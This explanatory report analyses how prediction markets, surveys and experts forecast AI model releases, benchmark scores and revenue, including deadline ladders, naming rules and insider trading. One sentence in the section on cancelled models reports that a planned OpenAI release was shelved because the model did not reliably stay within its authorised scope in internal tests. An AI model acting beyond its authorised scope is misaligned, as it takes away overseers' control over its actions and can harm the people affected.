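*When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), which opened the day after GPT-4's launch, drew many more forecasters, about 1,200. The final community prediction was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual date. On *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), the final prediction was 12 August, five days late. Users could keep revising their forecasts until the launch, so these final predictions are little evidence of what anyone foresaw in 2023 or 2024. The same is true of Metaculus' *Will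 OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), where 393 forecasters finished at 99.9% and the answer was yes.

*If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) is more informative because forecasting closed on 1 September 2021, 18 months before GPT-4 launched. The median forecast among its 37 forecasters was 21 August 2022, almost seven months too early. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous", so none of them received a score. Forecasters expected GPT-4 too early and GPT-6 too late, so these results don't show a consistent bias in either direction.

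### How news changes the odds

To adjust a base rate for news, a forecaster can convert it to odds and multiply by how many times more likely the news would be if a release were close than if it weren't. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026), a short market commentary, reports that Polymarket's price for a GPT-5.5 release by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in the week before that date, after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The odds rose from about 1.8:1 to about 13:1. If the leak was the only news, traders treated it as seven or eight times more likely if a release was close than if it wasn't.

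Forecasters usually guess that factor. Names of unreleased models appear in code for many reasons, so a forecaster would have to know how many earlier leaks led nowhere, but people remember the ones that came before a launch.

Traders gave the news about Astra far more weight than the base rate. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI described Astra as its "next major model". Six days later it disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused some internal work while it strengthened its controls. Past gaps alone gave about a 5% chance of a new whole-numbered GPT between mid-August and the end of September. On Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), traders were paying 78 cents on the dollar for a release by the end of September, which implies a 78% chance and multiplies the odds by about 65. The safety review was a reason to expect delay, but it also confirmed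 that OpenAI had a working model to test.

### Reading several deadlines together

Polymarket listed the Astra question with five deadlines. A release by 31 August is also a release by 30 September, so the prices should rise with the deadline, and the difference between two neighbouring prices is the probability of a release between those dates. These were the prices in about the middle of August:

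| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline | Same chance, if Astra was still unreleased at the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 31 August | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% | 31% |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% | 63% |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% | 50% |

The last column shows conditional forecasts. Traders gave a 38% chance that Astra would be released in the second half of September and a 60% chance that it would not be released by 15 September. If it had not been released by then, the chance of a release in the next 15 days was therefore 38/60, or 63%.

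A few days later, on 19 August, Sun Media's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Yahoo Finance, gave prices of 59% for a release by 15 September and 72% for one by 30 September. These prices imply about a 32% chance of a release in the second half of September if none came by the 15th (13 of the remaining 41 points). Traders had become slightly less confident of a release by the end of September but much more confident of one by the 15th. Somebody watching only the 30 September contract would have seen a small fall and concluded that the launch was slipping.

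The 40% in the table may have been a poor estimate, since traders had exchanged only $13,473 on the 15 September contract by then. Sun Media also reports that the chance of a GPT-6 release by 30 September stood at about 78% in July. The Astra market opened on 1 August, so that figure must either come from a different contract, perhaps the one that names GPT-6, or be the mid-August price misdated to July. Either way, it doesn't establish that the chance declined slowly from July to August.

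Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call a set of contracts like this a deadline ladder and treat each ladder as a single forecast of the date. They assume that, between two deadlines, an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each day. Their method, applied to the mid-August prices, gives about a 19% chance of a release by 3 September, the day the rollout began.

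Market prices for a series of deadlines show how likely traders think an event is and when they expect it. The price for the last deadline gives the chance that the event happens by then. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by that one gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier date, assuming it happens by the last. For Astra, dividing the September price of 78 by the October price of 89 gives 88%, so traders thought that a release by the end of October would probably come by the end of September.

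Fan and colleagues scored both parts with the log score across 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before the first public report, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of the unscheduled geopolitical events. They were on the right side for all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group, whose dates traders knew beforehand. A model launch falls between a surprise military strike and a central-bank meeting, because the company has a date in mind and sometimes hints at it. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse traders do on launches than on central-bank decisions.

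Fan and colleagues also show why a market's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it predicts releases. Polymarket has advertised that 90.4% of its markets were on the correct side of 50% a month before they resolved. But 74% of its yes-no markets resolve "no", so low prices are right most of the time. For example, a trader who always predicted "no" would have been right about the GPT-6 contracts with deadlines in March, June, July and early August 2026. A better test is to take only the events that happened and measure what share had a price above 50% beforehand.

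Nechepurenko points out that a "by this date" contract should also lose value each day that nothing happens, even without bad news. In late April 2026, the year-end contract on GPT-6's release stood at 84%, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, which tracks Polymarket data. With no news and a constant daily chance of release, it should have fallen to about 64% by mid-August. It was still at 84%, so the flat price reflected a good deal of encouraging news.

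### When the company chooses the name

In mid-August Polymarket also had contracts on a model called GPT-6. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* shows the 30 September contract at 43%, while the Astra contract for the same date was at 78%. The GPT-6 rules required that name, or general recognition as GPT-5's successor in the way GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3, and they excluded "GPT-5.5 or similar". The Astra rules accepted any name as long as it was the same model. OpenAI hadn't yet said what it would call the product.

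If any GPT-6 released by then would have been Astra, the two prices imply a 55% chance (43/78) that a September Astra would count as GPT-6. But traders also gave 84% to a GPT-6 by the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with that much doubt about the name unless they expected another model within months. The prices were probably just rough. The 43% price had fallen by 13.5 points in a day, on less than $8,000 of trading. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* shows a contract at 21%, but that price doesn't represent the judgement of a crowd, because the contract had attracted only $10.64 of trading since it opened and had a gap of 20 cents between what buyers offered and what sellers asked.

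OpenAI settled the matter by calling the model GPT-6 Astra, a name that the Astra rules had actually listed as a possibility.

Question writers can avoid specifying a model's name. A December 2025 Polymarket contract covered any "new frontier model" from OpenAI and drew $737,000 of trading. Its rules, reproduced on Struct, another site that displays Polymarket data, defined the term as a model that OpenAI describes as one of its most capable or as a next-generation flagship. Forecasters then have to predict how OpenAI will describe the model rather than what it will be called.

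### Partial releases

OpenAI began rolling out Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised in its launch post to give paying ChatGPT users access over the coming days. Whether 3 September counts as the release date depends on the forecasting question's rules. Polymarket required access for the general public, which could be through an open beta or open waiting list but not "any form of private access". Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required only an official announcement and commercial access for "at least some users". A limited launch to paying customers would satisfy Manifold's rule immediately, but would satisfy Polymarket's only when access widened. If the deadline fell between those two dates, Manifold's question would resolve yes and Polymarket's would resolve no.

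According to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), a Brazilian guide to AI markets, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. Polymarket's contracts on the release of "a Claude Mythos model" in June went to 100%, according to Struct's listing. Yet in mid-August, traders on Kalshi gave only a 17% chance that Anthropic would release Mythos publicly before 2027. Quoting either price as "the chance that Mythos comes out" without the market's rules will mislead people.

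Government intervention has also made release dates harder to predict. Three days after the June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable 5 until 1 July. According to Lance!, the government also asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The gaps between model releases from 2018 to 2025 include no such delays, so forecasters have to use their own judgement to account for them.

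### Models that never come out

A base rate built from past launches leaves out cancelled models, so it measures how long successful models took but not the chance that the next one will fail. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately the probability that the model never ships under the terms of the question, and scale down her forecast for each date accordingly. Forecasts of AGI dates that assume AGI arrives this century need the same adjustment.

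On 5 September, just after the GPT-6 rollout began, Polymarket showed a 29% chance that OpenAI would publicly release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October and a 74% chance by the end of the year. Traders had put only one dollar into the market by then, so these figures were hardly forecasts. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An earlier report of the October plan would have been accurate and a good reason to raise the forecast, even though OpenAI later shelved the plan.

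Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro attracted far more money. Lance! reported nearly $490,000 in trading on its release date by 14 August, when Kalshi's prices implied a 6% chance of a launch before 21 August and a 27% chance of one before the end of the month. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved the model. By then, Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. A forecaster who correctly expected a stronger Gemini model in the autumn would still have lost a bet on 3.5 Pro's release.

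These low August prices were sensible, but they don't show how many traders foresaw a cancellation. A price of 27% for the end of August is consistent with traders expecting the model in September or expecting it never to appear. Only contracts with later deadlines could distinguish these views, and even those can't separate a release after the last deadline from no release at all. In mid-August, for example, the Astra ladder left 11% for both a release after October and no release.

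### Markets on the "best" model

Traders can also bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date. Lance! reports that on 14 August 2026, Kalshi's contracts for the end of the year stood at 66.2% for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 9.4% for Grok, with more than $8.7 million traded.

"Best" here means ranked first on LM Arena, a site where visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry estimates each AI model's strength from these votes. If two models have strengths a and b, the estimated chance that a voter prefers the first is a/(a + b). Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a model's strength more than beating a weak one.

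The contract pays according to rank, so a model that voters prefer 51% of the time earns its backers as much as one that they prefer 70% of the time. If every company's models became twice as capable by December, the prices might not move. They could also jump when a company brings a launch forward by two weeks, even though nobody has built anything better. Forecasts of benchmark scores are more useful for predicting how capable AI will be at the end of the year.

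Voters also favour what they can judge in a few minutes. They can tell when an answer is clear and well written, but they may miss an error in a long proof, and they can't easily compare two programs that take days to check. A model that only approved organisations can use is unlikely to collect enough public votes to be ranked at all. The ranking also doesn't measure popularity, since by Lance!'s account ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users in May.

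A trader who buys Grok at nine cents because she expects a strong launch next week can sell at 30 cents if others get excited, regardless of the final ranking in December. So in the short run the price partly reflects guesses about how other traders will react.

### Trading by insiders

Many employees know a launch date before the public does, and they can profit by trading contracts on whether the launch will happen by a given date. Nechepurenko reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts of this form.

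In December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information, a technology news site. The site also reported that people bet nearly $10 million in a week on an OpenAI model release that month. Nobody has shown publicly that the four accounts' owners worked at OpenAI.

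OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, but disclosed neither the employee's name nor the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report, adds that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, including some on the release date of GPT-5. Unusual Whales looked at factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. These flags don't prove insider trading, because a new account with one large, successful bet could belong to an employee or to an enthusiast who made a lucky bet based on a leak.

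The best-documented insider-trading case involving an AI company's employee concerns search data rather than a model release. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using unpublished data on the year's most searched people. He allegedly changed his bets as the internal figures changed, according to Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

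Insiders can be useful to people who only read the prices. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that insider trading should only make markets more accurate, and that it is bad for traders but good for people seeking information. If an engineer who knows that the launch is on Thursday buys until the price reaches 95%, everyone else learns that a launch is close. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have tried to attract people with inside information for this reason.

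But the engineer profits at the expense of whoever sold to her, and that person could not have known what she knew. Prosecutors in the Google case similarly argue that insiders may not profit from trading on confidential business information. Insider trading can also make the market less accurate, which Alexander's argument leaves out. Outsiders who expect to trade against employees will demand better prices or stay away, and a market with few traders is easy to move. An employee with influence over the launch could even delay it to win a bet. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to bar trading by people who might hold confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome.

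It is unclear how much insiders improve a release forecast. Nechepurenko cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues in which 3.14% of Polymarket accounts accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. But the study identified only 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts as possible traders on secret information, so most of the well-informed minority may just be good at reading public news. Fan and colleagues found that a few large accounts do profit from the timing of geopolitical events. But adding those accounts' purchases to the current price didn't help predict whether an event would happen within days. If launches work the same way, a forecaster gains little from hunting for suspicious accounts, because the price already reflects what their owners know.

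## How accurate are one-year forecasts of AI progress?

The best benchmark score at the end of a year should be easier to forecast than a model's release date, because it depends on several laboratories and usually follows a visible trend. A single company decides the release date, and the answer to a question about it can depend on what the model is called or who is allowed to use it. AI Digest, a website that explains AI, tested this with a survey of forecasts for 2025. As a group, respondents were fairly accurate about benchmark scores, but they expected about half the revenue that three leading companies reached and about three times as much public concern as pollsters found.

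### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering the data, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Every question was optional. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reports that most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

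About 73% of AI Digest's respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years of it or less. Half of the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. LEAP's median expert gives 2050 for AGI, even though LEAP's definition doesn't require physical work. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If high expectations of AI bias forecasts, their forecasts should have been too high.

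| Question about the end of 2025 | Figure when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

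RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer work. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue times twelve. Public concern is the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. Where the table gives two starting figures, the second is OpenAI's result for its o3 model, announced in late December while the survey was still open.

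The respondents' median forecast was much more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. On OSWorld, for example, the median was 13 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 48 points too low. The median was also more accurate on revenue, despite the large miss, but less accurate on public concern.

Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from a test on only five of the seven problems, so the forecast error of 0.03 is partly due to luck. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

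AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its own models by the end of 2025, with each question covering one risk category.

| Category | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
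| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved | none |

The three resolved questions average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Without the third question, whose resolution is disputable, the average falls to 0.14. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule that question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its risk framework in April, dropping persuasion and redefining the biological and chemical category. Epoch AI's later analysis nevertheless lists it as a yes. Three questions are too few to judge anyone on, and they measure what a company reports about its models, which may differ from how dangerous the models are.

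### Why the forecasts missed

Some respondents started from old numbers. AI Digest told them that the best Cybench score was 35%. The organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A respondent who added 27 points to 35% to reach the median forecast of 62% would have reached 72% by starting from 45%, which would have halved the error.

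The revenue question had the same problem, because its $4.7 billion baseline used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The old figure therefore explains roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, because many respondents extrapolated two- or threefold growth a year, while revenue rose about 4.8 times.

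Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the calendar year, which would be lower. Epoch AI read the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the yearly total and 22 were unclear. It doubts that this confusion explains much, since anyone who multiplied the survey's figure would have got an annualised answer whatever they thought the figure meant.

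Other small groups made the same error. Seven forecasters answered Metaculus' question on the three companies' combined revenue (2024), and their median was $15.7 billion, with an upper quartile of $29.8 billion. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team put the question to nine people on Metaculus in February 2025, and their median was $18.2 billion, with an upper quartile of $26.2 billion. The outcome was above both upper quartiles.

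Failing to extrapolate also made forecasts of Cybench scores less accurate. Several respondents argued that the tasks were hard without explaining how that led to their number. Others guessed that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish the 82% score, which comes from Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had set up.

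The biological risk question would resolve yes if a model either helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to somebody with basic training. Many respondents argued, plausibly, that novel threats were a long way off. But they underestimated how likely a model was to meet the second condition, which Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 had done by the end of the year.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast, 88%, was too high. Respondents reasoned that laboratories train hard for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Some started from o3's score of 71.7%, which Binksmith and colleagues did not count because o3 had made five attempts at each problem. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and together they had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so to reach 88% a single model would have had to solve about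 as many problems as all of them combined.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since it estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI's own audit, released in February 2026, makes it more likely that they did. It found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, and these flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

Most respondents seem to have picked a round number for public concern, such as 1% or 2%. The few who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

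All these explanations come from the few dozen people who wrote out their reasons. They may have thought harder about the questions than the other forecasters did, and the reason someone writes down isn't always how they arrived at their forecast.

### An accurate median can hide inaccurate forecasts

The FrontierMath median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups whose medians missed in opposite directions. Respondents who answered before o3's announcement had a median of roughly 10%, about 30 points too low, and OpenAI's claimed score of 24% exceeded that forecast before 2025 had begun. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked respondents answered before the announcement and 275 after it. With a different mix, the pooled median could easily have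 been 20% or 50%.

To see whether individuals knew how uncertain they were, AI Digest let them add an 80% interval to each forecast. These are the shares of intervals that contained the outcome:

| Question | Intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
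| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasters. This is better than amateur forecasters' reputation would suggest, but there are two reasons to discount it. Fewer than 40% of each question's respondents gave an interval, and they were probably the more careful ones. The 906 intervals also cover only seven outcomes. If AI revenue had only tripled, nearly everyone would have looked better calibrated on that question with the same forecasts.

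Seven questions are also too few to establish an individual's calibration. Even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals will contain four or fewer of seven independent outcomes about 15% of the time.

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, found much stronger signs of overconfidence in a survey of his own readers. He wrote about 30 questions on what AI would do by 2027 and 2030 (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer. He offered to email people their forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030 so they could see how they were doing.

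*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that forecasters were consistently overconfident across all the questions. Overconfidence can be visible before the outcomes are known. If three people give 90% ranges of 60 to 75, 80 to 90 and 92 to 99 for the same score, at least two of them will be wrong. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them, even though anyone unsure could have entered 0 to 100%.

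That caps coverage for the contest question at about 50%, against a target of 90%. None of the questions had resolved when he wrote, so actual coverage hadn't been measured and could turn out much lower. AI Digest's respondents came far closer to their target. They forecast one year ahead instead of two to five, could skip the interval, and saw recent scores beside most questions. Any of these could explain the difference, and nobody has put both sets of questions to the same people.

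A forecaster can rank high despite a large error if most others made the same one. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra reports that she finished third in the AI Digest survey, even though she answered on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3's announcement. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was barely better than the median.

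Cotra first blamed the error in her revenue forecast on misreading the question. She had thought it asked for total revenue in 2025, which came out close to $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth rate, so the misreading had not affected her forecast. Without the written record, she might well have given herself credit for correctly forecasting total 2025 revenue.

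### Early and late timelines scored alike

The survey found no clear difference in how accurately people with early and late AGI dates forecast the next year's benchmarks. A difference might have suggested that one group understands AI better. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, and their average score on those questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people with later dates. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

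The respondents were about right on benchmarks, but this can't confirm their median date of 2030 for human-level machines, because the same results fit the forecasts of people with later dates equally well. The AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading of the results would put the world roughly on track for 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) checks progress more directly and puts events at about 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, the project's own scenario of rapid progress.

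A person can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and AGI to arrive late if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes workers useful. RE-Bench problems, for instance, have clear scores and quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks running in parallel.

### What a hit rate can show

The State of AI Report covers more years than any of these surveys. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, a rate of 48%, or 57% if each of the 13 partial hits counts as half a hit. Its 2025 predictions did worse than most, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

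Nobody can judge the 48% hit rate without knowing how likely the writers thought each prediction was. If they thought each was about 50% likely, 33 hits is almost exactly what they should have expected. At 80%, they should have expected about 55 hits and were badly overconfident. At 20%, they should have expected about 14 and were underconfident. The State of AI Report argues that most of its predictions were about unlikely events, and that always predicting that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well. That is plausible, but its writers also choose which events to predict, and nobody recorded beforehand how unlikely each one seemed.

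The record is useful mainly for showing the kinds of mistakes forecasters make. Many predictions were too early. A 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year failed by the deadline but came true later. Other predictions got the trend right but named the wrong company. These errors matter for AGI forecasts, where a person can be right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date by decades.

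Results by topic are available for the predictions up to 2024, and they suggest that technology companies' products are easier to forecast than deals or government actions. With half credit for partial hits, predictions about industry scored 75%, research 63%, and geopolitics and investment 38% each. But geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score by 25 points.

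### Benchmarks that outran LEAP's experts

The experts on LEAP are more senior than AI Digest's respondents and expect AGI later. Their early benchmark forecasts have been less accurate, though only a couple of questions have given clear results so far.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

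The forecasters were wrong, but by less than a five-year error suggests. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those already solved by some model. With 15 problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Since the question counts the best score on any set, one lucky result can permanently raise the answer, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

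The time-horizon forecast is harder to explain as noise. When the spring 2026 survey opened, METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was only 18 minutes below the experts'.

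The median expert's forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to the average since 2019, but METR reported in January that its 50% horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to about 11 hours by the end of December. At the UK AI Security Institute's estimated rate for the 80% horizon, a doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow to about six hours. The median expert seems to have used the long-run trend or expected recent progress to slow sharply.

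Strictly speaking, the experts' forecast hasn't been proven wrong yet. METR has published no dependable 80% time horizon above 3.4 hours since May, and it described its June measurements as not robust. But the question is about the longest horizon, which new models can raise but not lower, and several stronger models have come out since.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the public by 2037. If the horizon keeps doubling about every four months, it will pass eight hours within about six months of the May measurement.

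### Where the forecasts for 2026 stand

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up people's work. Manifold runs markets on several of the same questions, and Cotra published her own forecasts in January. The Manifold medians below are estimates from the odds traders gave each range in March or April.

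| Question about the end of 2026 | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra 169, Manifold about 174 | 167 in September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Cotra $110 billion | $105 billion in August, without xAI |
| Longest 50% time horizon | Cotra 24 hours | At least 16 hours in May |
| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Manifold about 3.9 months | 3.7 months in February |
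| Americans' view of AI, benefits minus drawbacks | Manifold about −14 points | −11 points before the survey |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, 13 points above the best score when Cotra made her forecast. She forecast 169 by extrapolating growth of 15.5 points a year. At that pace, the best score would gain another four or five points by the end of December, passing her forecast but falling short of the traders' median on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*. A strong release in the next three months could make the traders' forecast more accurate than hers.

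Revenue has again grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August, close to Cotra's December median for three companies. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI alone was near $70 billion. If that is right, and Anthropic has stayed at the $65 billion reported for July, the total has already passed her median by about $25 billion. Cotra's 20th-to-80th percentile range is $60 billion to $300 billion, so her forecast may still turn out well calibrated.

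The companies' own plans were lower still. According to Epoch AI, reports to investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for four times at most. Because OpenAI was the larger company at the start of the year, the two plans together implied at most about a threefold rise. The actual rise had reached 3.5 times by August. Companies have reasons to budget cautiously, but it is understandable that outsiders missed growth the companies hadn't planned for either.

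The time-horizon questions may never get a clear answer. Cotra's forecast had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called it much too conservative. METR, where she now works, had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She guessed the true time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, but doubted her colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure it. METR has since said its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

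The same limit could also affect Manifold's question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* To settle it, the organisers take the record-setting models of the previous 12 months, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and divide ln 2 by the slope. One trader calculated that if METR had stopped publishing after Opus 4.6, the answer would have been 3.7 months. The method still needs measurements, though a fitted line depends less on a single noisy one than the final value does.

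Cotra added ten forecasts about specific tasks, each with roughly 80% confidence. She expects that by the end of the year AI will be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a typical wedding for 100. If she is well calibrated, about two of the ten forecasts will be wrong. Many of the forecasts will be hard to test directly, and she plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know AI well, so outsiders may not be able to check her score.

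Public opinion is the least settled question. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* depends on the last American poll on the subject in 2026 by YouGov, a polling company. The question will count as ambiguous if YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of the year. Traders gave about a 15% chance that more Americans would see net benefits than net drawbacks. Cotra forecast that optimists would lead by 4 points, but she was using a different poll, in which they had recently led by 4.4. The two polls' starting figures differ by about 15 points, more than most forecasters would expect opinion to move in a year.

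## Who forecasts AI progress most accurately?

AI experts have a better record than superforecasters on questions about AI, but that record covers only a few questions, and both groups expected much less progress than occurred. AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, but nobody seems to have published scores for their forecasts of AI progress.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

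In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether models can recognise actions in videos and objects in images that somebody has altered to fool them. The 60 to 70 forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their forecasts with the first year's results:

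| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach 52% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that pace surprisingly fast.

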